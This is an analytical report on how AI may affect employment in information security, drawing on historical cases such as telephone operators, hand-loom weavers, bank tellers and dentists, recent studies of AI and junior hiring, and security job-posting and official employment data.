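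German law protects tax advisers by restricting who may become one, but it doesn't restrict who does the bookkeeping in their offices. Brüll and colleagues gave employers official ratings, which estimated that computers could do 62% of advisers' core tasks and 100% of clerks'. Employers still kept their hiring plans for clerks, so a job can survive technology that could replace it, even without legal protection. However, employers made these plans in late 2024 and early 2025, when AI was much less capable.

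### When no human task remains

Complementary tasks protect workers only while at least one of those tasks needs a person. *Automation, Partial and Full* analyses a job with several steps and finds that automating some of them raises demand for human work on the others, while automating all of them lowers it, because machines then compete with people instead of complementing them.

Average pay could be a misleading guide to how close that point is. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy approaching full automation, in which the number of jobs and workers' total pay shrink at the same rate. Average pay in the remaining jobs can therefore hold steady or even rise. If 10,000 analysts each earn $130,000 and only 100 keep their jobs at the same salary, the occupation's total pay falls from $1.3 billion to $13 million, but its average pay doesn't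 change.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won’t automate most jobs*, reports on a paper which argues that many jobs would survive artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever people can, because they would not be worth the trouble of automating. This offers little comfort to security staff, because they are well paid, so replacing them would save a lot of money, and an economy run by AI would depend heavily on the computers they protect.

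Forecasts of when AI could do all human work vary widely, partly because of how the question is asked. In late 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but did not reach a 50% chance that machines could take over every occupation until 2116. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should have been much closer.

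Forecasters have since moved their dates earlier. By late 2026, some expected AI to beat top experts at nearly all tasks before 2030, while others expected full automation around 2040 or later. Security work could be fully automated sooner than the economy as a whole, because it involves little physical work and much of it is done on a screen.

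## How have earlier occupations disappeared or shrunk?

Machines have rarely taken over a whole occupation. *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) compares the roughly 270 occupations in the 1950 US census with those that remained in 2010. According to Time, Bessen attributed only one disappearance to automation, that of the elevator operator.

Early elevators needed someone to control the speed and stop the car level with the floor. According to Fox News, inventors had an automatic version by 1900, but Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable riding it. In 1945 a strike by operators and other building staff kept many New Yorkers from reaching their offices, which gave landlords a reason to switch to automatic elevators. According to ECN (2019), receptionists and security guards took over some of the operators' work, such as greeting visitors and directing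 them to the right office. There is little documentation of what happened to the operators themselves.

Bessen counted only one occupation eliminated by automation, but another 37 also disappeared, 32 because demand for them fell and five because newer technology overtook them. The World Economic Forum's *One. That's how many careers automation has eliminated* (2017) gives boarding-house keepers as an example of falling demand and telegraph operators as an example of newer technology. Telegraph operators lost their work partly because people could telephone each other instead. Economists have good reason to separate this from automation, but the distinction would have mattered little to operators who lost their jobs.

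The other 232 occupations stayed on the list, even if few people still worked in them. Hundreds of thousands of Americans worked as telephone operators in 1950, for example, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics now counts only a few thousand, excluding those who answer switchboards for particular employers. Information security could likewise lose almost all its workers and still count as a surviving occupation by Bessen's measure.

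Bessen also found that occupations using computers had grown faster than others since 1980, partly by taking work from other occupations. When publishers adopted desktop software, for example, graphic designers took over much of what typesetters had done. Publishers still needed pages laid out, but typesetters had to learn new skills to keep doing that work.

### Telephone operators

In 1920, an American who wanted to make a call told an operator whom to ring, and the operator connected the call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 2% of working women had this job. With dial telephones, callers dialed numbers themselves, and machines at the telephone exchange connected the calls.

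Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) use automatic call switching as their example of a technology that sharply reduces demand for an occupation, because connecting calls was most of a telephone operator's job. They contrast it with software that files an economist's expenses, which takes over one small task and leaves the economist more time for other work.

Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened to the operators and to the young women who would otherwise have taken the job. AT&T, which ran most of the US network, switched to dialling one city at a time, often for reasons unrelated to the local job market. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in 1939. This let Feigenbaum and Gross compare cities that had switched with similar ones that hadn't. Their main sample covers 2,845 cities with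 up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had switched by 1940.

Inventors had built automatic telephone switches before 1900, but AT&T started installing them only around 1919 and finished in 1978. Feigenbaum and Gross (2023), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that the process was slow because operators' work was tied to nearly everything else the company did. Before a city could change over, AT&T had to get approval from regulators, hand out new telephones and print new directories, which took two or three years, although the changeover itself took only a few minutes. After a city changed over, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%.

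National figures hid this for years:

| Year | Operators in telephone companies | Operators in other businesses | Bell (AT&T) telephones with dials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 73,000 | 2,400 | none |
| 1920 | 134,600 | 5,700 | almost none |
| 1930 | 182,000 | 22,800 | 32% |
| 1940 | 152,700 | 41,200 | 60% |

Telephone companies employed 35% more operators in 1930 than in 1920, although almost a third of Bell telephones already had dialling, because the network was growing and cities without dialling needed more operators every year. An operator who looked only at national employment in 1930 might have thought the job was safe.

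Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had put online to follow individual women, because women usually changed their surnames when they married. They traced about 27,500 operators from one census to the next, ten years later, and compared them with working women of similar age and family circumstances in the same neighbourhoods.

In cities that kept manual switchboards, operators were about 24 percentage points more likely than their neighbours to be working as operators ten years later. Where dialling replaced manual switchboards, it reduced this difference by about 8 points. The effect was limited because up to 40% of operators left the job each year anyway.

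Operators over 25 did worst. Ten years later, they were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job than operators in cities without dialling. Among operators of all ages who were still working, dialling raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points and left them in occupations that paid about 5% less on average. A 1933 US government survey covered 78 women who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, in shops, offices and factories. Many had been unemployed for a time and then earned less.

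Young women who reached working age after the switch fared much better. The share of them with jobs barely changed, rising by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, though the estimate is too imprecise to firmly rule out a fall of 0.66 points, the size of the loss in operator jobs. Among young women who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 points, while the share in restaurants rose by 0.8 and the share working as typists, stenographers and secretaries rose by 0.5. The youngest more often went into restaurants, so the average pay of the occupations held by working women aged 16 to 20 fell by about 2%.

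Feigenbaum and Gross found that most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had never employed secretaries before. A doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, for example. Feigenbaum and Gross suggest that some employers had wanted such staff but could not compete with the telephone company for them. Cheaper or faster telephone calls do not explain this recovery. AT&T often raised its prices after a switch, and they estimate that dialling saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone.

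The recovery depended on whether other employers could hire. In cities where the Great Depression was most severe, young women's employment did fall after the switch. Most operators were white, and AT&T hired no Black operators until after 1940, so the women who lost these jobs may have had more alternatives than other women.

If AI took over junior security work in a similar way, the telephone case suggests that young people could suffer less than expected. Ross predicts that beginners will be the first to suffer, and beginners did lose most of the operator jobs. Operators still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and emergencies, which required more experience. White, American-born women aged 16 to 25 made up 69% of telephone companies' operators in 1920 and 28% in 1940. But young women found other work, while established operators lost careers they had spent years building.

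### Hand-loom weavers

British cotton weavers prospered for a shorter time, and it ended much worse. Factories began spinning cotton by machine in the 1770s and expanded quickly in the 1780s. Yarn became cheap, and merchants needed far more people to weave it. Allen (2016) reports in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* that Britain had nearly a quarter of a million weavers at the peak, around 1810 to 1820. By the early 19th century about one British man in ten wove cotton, earning two or three times as much as a labourer.

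Allen argues that these high wages helped end the occupation. William Horrocks patented a commercially usable power loom in 1803. Allowing for stoppages, its shuttle crossed the cloth about 35 times a minute, compared with 65 for a good hand weaver. Factories could still make money from it because they ran it 12 to 14 hours a day and hired women, who earned less than hand weavers, to operate it. Another new machine prepared the yarn, so one woman and an assistant could run two looms.

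Allen calculates that at the weavers' actual earnings, a mill owner could make a 15% return with a loom that ran at 38 crossings a minute. If weavers had earned only a building labourer's wage, cloth would have been cheaper and the loom would have needed about 64 crossings a minute to be worth buying. Looms did not reach that speed until around 1820. Without high wages, inventors would have had to work on the loom for far longer before it earned anything, and they might have given up.

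Power looms needed small changes to weave linen, but manufacturers in Ulster still used hand weavers in the 1840s because their labour cost only about a shilling a day. After the Irish famine killed many people and drove others abroad, wages rose and power looms spread.

In England, weavers' pay collapsed before their numbers did. A weaver effectively received what was left of the price of the cloth after the merchant had paid for yarn and other costs. According to Allen, a standard piece of cloth sold for 279 pence on average between 1800 and 1814. If it had sold for 249 pence, only 11% less, a good weaver would have earned no more than a building labourer. As looms became faster, the price of cloth fell, and the loss came largely out of the weaver's share.

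Hand weavers' earnings collapsed in the 1820s, but many kept working. The statistician George Wood estimated in 1910 that there were about 240,000 hand weavers in 1830, as many as in 1820. The number then fell to 123,000 in 1840, 43,000 in 1850 and 10,000 in 1860. By the middle of the century, building labourers earned three to four times as much as the remaining hand weavers.

Salaried security staff are less exposed to this kind of decline, because employers usually cut jobs before they cut pay. The closer parallel is with independent researchers who live on the rewards companies pay for reporting flaws. If AI agents report most flaws first, these researchers could keep working full time while their income falls, and employment figures would not show it.

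High pay may also encourage automation in security, as it did in weaving. An AI tester that works half as well as a person may be worth buying if the person is expensive, and income from sales can pay for improvements. A shortage of skilled workers helps them for a while but also makes it more profitable to replace them.

### Bank tellers

Bank tellers kept their jobs for decades after cash machines, introduced in the 1970s, took over one of their main tasks. The economist David Autor, quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Technological Unemployment* (2018), notes that the number of cash machines in the United States rose from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010. Yet the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

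Bessen, whose work Autor cites, explains that cash machines made branches cheaper to run. The average urban branch needed over a third fewer tellers in 2004 than in 1988, but banks opened over 40% more urban branches, which nearly made up for the loss. The machines were not the only reason for this growth, because states had also relaxed laws that limited where banks could open branches. Tellers also came to spend less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

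The number of bank tellers in the United States fell by more than a third between 2010 and 2023, to about 350,000, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which expected it to keep falling. Tellers are the most popular example of automation that doesn't destroy jobs, but accounts of them usually stop in 2010. Cash machines had taken over one of the tasks done in a branch. By 2023 customers had also begun to bank on computers and phones, which removed most of their reasons to visit, and banks were closing branches.

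Bank tellers faced a gentler decline than telephone operators did. Teller employment fell about 3% to 4% a year, and because many tellers leave anyway, banks could shrink the workforce largely by not replacing them. The occupation still has tens of thousands of openings a year.

Security monitoring could follow a similar path. At first, AI might make monitoring cheaper, and monitoring firms might gain enough clients to keep their analysts. Later, cloud computing companies might include monitoring in their service at no extra charge. Clients would then have no reason to hire a monitoring firm, however good its analysts were. The analysts could not tell from the earlier growth whether this change was coming.

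### Dentists

Dentistry is a rare example of a profession whose main problem shrank because of prevention. Grand Rapids, Michigan, began adding fluoride to its drinking water in 1945 to prevent tooth decay, and much of the country followed. The average American 12-year-old had four decayed, missing or filled permanent teeth in the late 1960s, but only 1.3 by around 1990. Fluoride toothpaste, which spread during the same period, caused part of the decline.

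In 2009 the economists Katherine Ho and Matthew Neidell studied how dentists responded to water fluoridation by comparing US counties that extended it at different times. They found somewhat fewer dental practices and employees where more people had fluoridated water. The profession as a whole adjusted mainly by training fewer people. The number of new dental students fell by over a third between the late 1970s and the late 1980s, and several schools closed. Reduced government funding and fears of a surplus of dentists contributed, so fluoride can't explain the whole decline.

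The United States still has about 200,000 dentists. People who lose fewer teeth when young have more teeth to treat when old, and richer patients pay to have their teeth straightened or whitened. Security practitioners might similarly find new work on the systems that survive, such as deciding what AI agents are allowed to do.

Dentists had some advantages that security staff lack. Tooth decay declined over decades, so most practising dentists could reach retirement while students chose other careers. The law also reserves most dental work for licence holders, whereas almost anyone may configure a firewall. Unlike a security breach, tooth decay involves no attacker who looks for another way to damage a tooth after fluoride prevents a cavity.

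That last difference makes lasting demand more likely in security than in dentistry. But prevention needs upkeep even when nobody is trying to defeat it. *Projected Outcomes of Removing Fluoride From US Public Water Systems* (2025) estimates that ending fluoridation would increase tooth decay and cost the country $9.8 billion over five years. If software makers stopped checking their code for flaws, the flaws would presumably return too.

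### What became of the carriage makers

In an essay for CERIAS, Spafford uses the replacement of horses by cars to argue that new technologies reshape fields without ending them. In 1900, New York had about 100,000 working horses, which left about 2.5 million pounds of manure on its streets every day. Planners had met there in 1898 to discuss the problem, but they ended their ten-day conference after three days because none of them could see a solution. By 1912, cars outnumbered horses on the city's streets. Stables and carriage makers lost their business, while car factories, road builders and motels created jobs that nobody at the conference could have predicted.

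Spafford says computing has been through similar changes. People expected easier programming languages to make programmers unnecessary, but employers hired more programmers for more ambitious projects. They also expected cloud computing to let companies do without their own technical staff, but most companies needed different staff, and often more of them.

In Spafford's comparison, penetration testers do the work of the people who cleaned up after the horses, and the need for cleaning will last until companies change how they make software. Spafford accepts that many testers will lose their present work, and expects their training to suit them for growing areas such as:

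- designing secure systems
- protecting people against deception
- investigating attacks
- detecting and responding to intruders
- formal verification
- setting traps for attackers

The comparison with street cleaners understates the danger to security testers. Street cleaners lost work because horses left the streets. Testers could similarly lose work if software improves, but they also face machines that do the testing itself, so testing could continue with very few testers even if companies never improve their software.

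A field can also survive while most of the people in it lose their jobs. Transport continued after horses were replaced because the word covers any means of moving people and goods. Weaving also survived, and British mills made far more cotton cloth in 1860 than in 1810, but by 1860 almost all the hand weavers had gone. Spafford may be right that there will be more security work in twenty years than there is today, but a tester who is 45 now could still have no job in the field.

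Spafford adds that the carriage maker found other work and that the new jobs were better on average. Some carriage firms adapted, such as Studebaker, which went from making wagons to making cars. But the essay gives no figures on what happened to the workers, and an average doesn't show who gets the better jobs. Automatic telephone exchanges created work for technicians, but AT&T mostly hired men to do it. The women at the switchboards had to look for other work, and the older ones often ended up worse off.

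The limits of the new machines also mattered. A telephone switch could connect calls but could not take dictation, so a young woman who would once have become an operator could become a secretary. A power loom still needed someone to tie broken threads. Horses had no such alternative because engines could do nearly everything that people had used them for, so the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1920 to about 3 million in 1960. The economist Wassily Leontief warned in the 1980s that human workers might be displaced in the same way.

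Whether security staff are more like the secretaries or the horses depends on how many tasks AI leaves them. Spafford argues that language models recombine what people have already written, reason poorly about anything new, and lack experienced workers' knowledge of their organisations. The argument about new problems is weaker now that AISI has watched models test their own hypotheses and build their own tools while breaking into its hardest network. The argument about local knowledge is stronger, because an AI system still can't take into account that three contractors are coming back next month unless someone has given it that information.

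Some areas that Spafford expects to grow may not create many jobs. AI agents already sort alerts and write formal proofs, and Spafford expects AI to help with proofs and traps for attackers. Demand for this work could grow several times over while the number of people doing it stays the same.

The recovery after telephone automation also depended on secretarial work that machines could not yet do. AI can now do much of the work in occupations close to information security, including programming, system administration and technical writing, so a security analyst who loses a job to AI may find the obvious alternatives shrinking too.

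## Has AI reduced employment in other occupations so far?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have found no general fall in employment in the occupations where AI is most useful. But employers have hired fewer young people into some of those occupations, especially programming, and economists disagree about how much of this drop is due to AI.

### What an exposure score measures

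Most studies start by scoring each occupation's exposure to AI, meaning how much of its work AI could speed up. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) describes the most widely used method, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues developed. They had people and GPT-4 rate about 19,000 tasks from a US government database of occupations. A task is exposed if a language model could halve the time it takes. Tasks that would also need extra software count for half. An occupation with 20 tasks, 8 exposed directly and 6 with extra software, scores (8 + 3) / 20 = 0.55.

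A high score does not predict job losses, because customers may buy enough extra work at a lower price to keep everyone employed. The score also does not show whether employers have started using AI.

Older scores of occupations' exposure to AI often disagree. Schaal notes that one based on patents has a correlation of only 0.31 with one based on AI test results. Newer scores agree better, and Eloundou's has a correlation above 0.7 with what people ask Microsoft's Bing Copilot to do. Anthropic takes a more direct approach, matching conversations with its Claude models to occupations and separating those in which people hand over a task from those in which they work on it with the model.

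### Young workers on US payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of exposed occupations, uses payroll records from ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. It divides their occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the two most exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest. A year earlier the gap was 15%.

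Older workers had no comparable gap. Total employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose by 4%, compared with 6% across the sample. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even a large change in their employment barely affects the total.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, and their basic pay hardly changed relative to others'. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly work with it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that young workers were affected more because beginners rely on knowledge from schools and textbooks, which models have also learned, while experienced workers rely more on what they have learned on the job.

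### Could something else explain the gap?

US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and many employers cut back on hiring. Remote work had also spread during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore adjusted for how sensitive each occupation is to interest rates, how many of its workers have degrees, and how common remote work is. The table compares employment growth for people aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed fifth of occupations with growth in the least exposed fifth:

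| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Remote work | 15.2 points |
| Education | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Education explains about half of the gap and interest rates almost none. After all three adjustments, the remaining 8 points could be due to chance. The adjustment for education is hard to interpret. AI may be best at the work that degrees prepare people for, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. If graduates were struggling for some other reason, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the smaller, adjusted gap is closer to the truth.

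Earlier over-hiring explains some of the decline but not all. Employment in exposed occupations grew about 13 points more than in the least exposed ones early in the pandemic, but that lead was gone by November 2022. Exposed occupations then fell 17 points behind. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations barely changes the result.

ADP's customers also differ from US employers in general. In a large government survey, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, which could be chance. In the ADP data, it was 13.2 points. The results are close for professional, information and financial services, where both sources show a gap of more than 20 points, and differ most for education, health and public administration.

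Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, think that remote work is the main cause of the fall in hiring of beginners. Managers find it harder to supervise and train beginners who work from home, which makes them less attractive to hire. The occupations that suit remote work are largely the ones exposed to AI, with a correlation of 0.77 between the two rankings. Software developers are near the top of both rankings and electricians are near the bottom.

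Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Considered separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work predicted similar falls in the share of new hires who were junior. When Lambert and Schindler included both, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

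Brynjolfsson and colleagues then repeated this analysis on the ADP records as closely as they could, and exposure to AI still predicted a decline. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler mostly used online résumés and classified workers as junior by their role, while the ADP study used payrolls and classified them by age. Comparing occupations is unlikely to settle the matter, because few are exposed to AI but unsuited to remote work, or suited to remote work but not exposed to AI.

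### Employers that use AI

Researchers can estimate AI's effect on employment by comparing employers that use AI with similar ones that don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 workers in Denmark to government records of pay and hours up to December 2024. The workers came from 7,000 workplaces and 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, accountants and journalists.

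Humlum and Vestergaard found that earnings and hours changed no more for workers who used chatbots than for similar workers who didn't. Employment at workplaces that encouraged chatbots also did not change relative to other workplaces. They could rule out average effects larger than 2%. About 85% of users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks.

Denmark had also lost early-career jobs in several exposed occupations, but the losses were no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. Humlum and Vestergaard calculate that these workplaces could account for at most 0.14 percentage points of the roughly 0.6-point fall in the share of workers who were early in their careers.

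In the United States, *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025; latest version May 2026) found that junior employment at firms using AI fell by about 9% relative to other firms within six quarters, mostly through slower hiring. Senior employment kept growing as before. The study covers about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. It counts a firm as using AI if the firm has advertised a job for someone to build generative AI into its work, which 10,433 firms had done.

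These firms had committed more to AI than a Danish workplace that only encouraged staff to use a chatbot, which may explain part of the difference. But junior employment began to fall in early 2023, before most firms could have automated much. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that employers stopped hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those employers expected too much of AI, some of the jobs may come back. The firms that committed to AI may also differ from others in ways the study could not measure.

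Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*, found a way to reduce this last problem. They studied 5,414 large firms that already used GitHub to manage their code when it launched Copilot, an AI programming assistant, for businesses in January 2023. Large firms review such contracts on a fixed schedule, and buying Copilot was much easier during a review. Firms had set these schedules before Copilot existed, so whether a firm's review came early or late had nothing to do with its hiring plans. (Dillon works for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.)

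A year after their review, firms were 20 percentage points more likely to have Copilot than firms still waiting for a review, and they hired 7.6% fewer technical staff. Most firms would have made the same choice about Copilot whenever their review took place. If the whole difference in hiring came from the firms that bought Copilot because of the review, technical hiring at those firms fell by 29%, from about 55 hires a quarter to 39. The timing of reviews made no difference to technical hiring before Copilot's launch, or to the hiring of accountants and other non-technical professionals after it.

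Hiring fell most for junior software engineers, by roughly 40%. Firms hired as many experienced software engineers as before, but the new hires had about 1.3 more years of experience and were more likely to have a postgraduate degree. Hiring of systems and infrastructure engineers did not change. Firms did not dismiss more people, and their total number of technical staff was no different after a year.

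This result is less at odds with the Danish one than it seems. The fall is 16 hires per firm each quarter, and the firms average 8,000 employees, so it is about 0.07% of the workforce each month. Humlum and Vestergaard could only rule out changes in monthly job creation larger than 0.5% of employment, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size. Most of their 11 occupations also involve little programming, and their estimates for software developers alone are imprecise.

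Raymond and Dillon also help to explain why other studies conflict. Firms that adopted Copilot were already hiring more than others, so comparing them with other firms makes AI look better for jobs than it is. Comparing occupations can make it look worse, by attributing to AI a slump that has other causes. Among firms that never bought Copilot, the average monthly hiring rate fell from 2.7% to 1.8% between January 2022 and December 2024. Raymond and Dillon estimate that wider economic conditions account for at least half of the fall in technical hiring after 2022.

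A smaller junior share of staff doesn't always mean fewer junior jobs. Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, used employment records from 41 countries to study the foreign branches of companies that use AI. The junior share fell at these branches, mainly because they employed more senior people. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI*, found that permanent hires of young people in France had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI. But total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms.

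Young Americans who don't get these jobs seem mostly to find others. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among recent US graduates in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers or other groups of workers. Similarly, when telephone exchanges became automatic, young women's employment barely changed, but more of them worked in restaurants. Unemployment figures would not show whether graduates are now taking worse jobs. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that Yale's Budget Lab also found no clear link between AI and employment in October.

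### Freelancers and translators

AI can affect freelancers faster than employees, since a client can just stop ordering. Xiang Hui and colleagues studied Upwork, a freelancing website, after the release of ChatGPT. According to Schaal, freelancers in the most affected occupations received 2% fewer orders and earned 5% less, and the effect was larger for more skilled freelancers. The study covers only ChatGPT's early months, when the model was far weaker than current ones.

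Later evidence also suggests that clients are replacing freelancers with AI. In *Payrolls to Prompts*, Stevens (2026) examined company spending and estimated that AI cost firms 20 to 25 times less than the labour it replaced. Stevens warns that total demand for labour may not fall, because firms may hire people to set up and maintain AI systems. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) also found that AI was replacing people in writing and translation work on online platforms.

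Translators have competed with machines for longer than most workers. Carl Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more and less, and estimated in 2025 that machine translation had prevented the creation of about 28,000 translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. The occupation still grew over that period, even though free translation software was available throughout.

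Freelancers can also gain from AI, because they spend so much time on unpaid work such as writing proposals. *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work* (Latif, 2026) estimated that AI would greatly change how freelancers in writing, transcription, programming and virtual assistance work, but would threaten their income less, partly because it speeds up the unpaid tasks. Latif then surveyed 52 freelancers in Nairobi, who reported more competition, but the sample is too small to show how many lost income. Independent researchers who hunt for software flaws also do unpaid work, since they earn nothing for the hours they spend on code that turns out to be sound. AI could save them many of those hours, but it gives their competitors the same advantage.

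### What the data cannot show yet

AI models have only recently become able to work alone for a day or more, and most of the studies end before that. The ones with the newest data don't know which employers use AI:

| Study | Data end | How it identifies AI use by employers |
|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | December 2024 | Survey of workers |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | Early 2025 | Job advertisements |
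| Raymond and Dillon | June 2025 | Copilot purchases |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | June 2026 | It doesn't |
| Fairlie and Wu | August 2026 | It doesn't |

During the period Raymond and Dillon studied, Copilot mainly suggested code and answered questions while a programmer did the work. Anthropic and Cursor released business versions of their competing programming tools in August and October 2025, just after the study's data end. GPT-6 Astra, which took a median of 43 hours to break into the AI Security Institute's hardest test network, came out after the ADP records end.

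The exposure scores are also out of date. Eloundou's ratings describe how much time GPT-4 could save on a task, so an occupation that GPT-4 could not help with counts as unexposed even if an agent can now do its work. If such occupations are losing jobs, the studies count those losses in the comparison group and underestimate AI's effect.

Comparisons between firms can't measure the effect on the whole economy. Suppose firms that use AI cut junior hiring by 10%, and other firms cut it by 6% because they expect to use AI soon. A comparison would find an effect of only 4 percentage points. It can also exaggerate the total loss if people who would have worked at the first group of firms find jobs at the second.

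Lower hiring also reduces employment slowly. A firm with 8,000 employees that hires 16 fewer people each quarter will have 64 fewer employees (0.8%) after one year and 320 fewer (4%) after five, if nothing else changes. Researchers should be able to detect the effect of newer agents on hiring sooner. Software companies also sell their new AI products when customers review existing contracts, so researchers can use Raymond and Dillon's method again once enough firms have bought agents.

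## What has happened to security jobs so far?

US employers are advertising about a quarter fewer security jobs than a year ago, and many managers say AI has already reduced their security staff. But advertisements show only hiring plans, and the official employment figures stop in 2025, before most of the decline in advertisements.

### A quarter fewer advertisements in the United States

The most detailed count comes from CyberSN, a cybersecurity recruitment company. It removes duplicates from online job advertisements collected by a data firm, JobSpikr, and sorts them by the work they describe, because job titles in security are inconsistent. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) gives 235,786 US postings for January to September 2026, 26.4% fewer than the 320,210 in the same months of 2025 and the lowest figure in the four years CyberSN has covered.

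Much of the fall comes from the choice of 2025 as the comparison, because that year was unusually high. In the same months of 2024 there were 244,911 postings, so 2026 is only 3.7% below 2024. CyberSN also publishes totals for whole calendar years. Subtracting the nine-month figures from these gives the number of postings in each October to December, which makes it possible to compare full years ending in September:

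| Twelve months to September | US security postings |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 324,781 |
| 2025 | 413,437 |
| 2026 | 307,932 |

The boom therefore began around October 2024 and lasted about a year. Most of the fall had happened by the end of 2025. Employers posted 23% fewer advertisements from October to December 2025 than in the same months of 2024. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that postings in the three quarters of 2026 differed by no more than 1.5%. CyberSN thinks demand may have settled at a lower level, but it cannot tell whether employers now want fewer security staff or 2025 was exceptional.

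The timing makes AI a less likely cause of the fall in job postings. AI models first broke into an entire test network in April 2026 and improved quickly after that. If these abilities were reducing hiring, postings should have kept falling through the summer, but they stayed level. AI could still have contributed earlier, since employers may stop hiring for work they expect AI to take over later.

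### Growth in the G7, by another count

The AI Workforce Consortium reports the opposite trend, based on advertisements on the job site Indeed in the G7 countries. According to Cisco, which founded the group, security postings between October 2025 and March 2026 were 9.5% higher than a year earlier. In the six months before that, they had grown by 6.8%.

Geography probably doesn't explain the difference. CyberSN's figures for late 2025 indicate that security postings in the United States fell by 23%. If the United States accounts for half of all G7 security postings, postings in the other six countries would have had to rise by about 42% to produce the Consortium's 9.5% overall increase.

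A likelier explanation is that the two groups count different things, which can make a large difference. The Wall Street Journal's *Cloudy Outlook for Cyber Jobs as AI Fills Security Gaps* (2026) reports figures from CompTIA, an industry association. New US security postings fell 24% between January and November 2025, from 12,071 to 9,215, while openings fell only 8%, from 26,786 to 24,612. Openings can fall more slowly than new postings if employers take longer to fill each job. November is also a slow month for hiring, so part of both declines is seasonal. CompTIA's monthly figures for late 2025 are less than half of CyberSN's, although both cover the United States.

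The two sources also disagree about AI skills. The Consortium found that the share of security postings asking for them doubled in a year, from 14.2% to 28.5%. CyberSN found that the share mentioning AI or machine learning fell from 15.1% to 14.6%, though it reached 20% in September 2026. *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) lists the Consortium's other founders, including Google, IBM, Microsoft and Accenture. These companies sell AI, or training and advice on using it, and gain if workers think they need AI skills. CyberSN's business depends on employers wanting to hire, so reporting a fall goes against its interest, which makes its figure somewhat more credible. However, a change in the websites that JobSpikr covers could still have exaggerated the 2025 boom.

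The Consortium's best-known finding is that advertisements with a senior title grew by 65% year on year in the six months from October 2025 to March 2026, while those with a junior title grew by 5.9%. But senior titles made up only 6.7% of postings and junior titles 0.7%. The other 92.6% had neither and grew by an implied 5% to 7%, so junior postings grew about as fast as most others. Some of the growth in senior postings may have come from employers adding "senior" to the titles of jobs they were already advertising.

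### Official figures up to 2025

Official statistics show security employment growing until at least 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys US employers each May. Its count of information security analysts was 179,430 in 2024, according to *Information Security Analysts salary* (2026), a web page that reproduces the data. officeblues, a similar site, gives 190,650 for 2025, a rise of 6%. (The 192,900 in the Bureau's handbook also includes people who work for themselves.)

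A separate survey of households found faster growth. FRED's *Employed full time*, a table on the US central bank's data service, gives 156,000 full-time security analysts in 2022, 232,000 in 2024 and 251,000 in 2025. The upward trend is clear, but the yearly changes are unreliable because the survey reaches few security analysts, who are only about one in 640 US workers. For example, it recorded an implausible 34% rise between 2022 and 2023.

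Few security analysts were out of work in 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* puts their unemployment rate at 2.1%, or about 5,000 people. The rate was 3.3% for all computer and mathematical occupations, 7.1% for software testers and 10.6% for web developers. But the analyst rate excludes people who left security for another job and graduates who never got their first security job.

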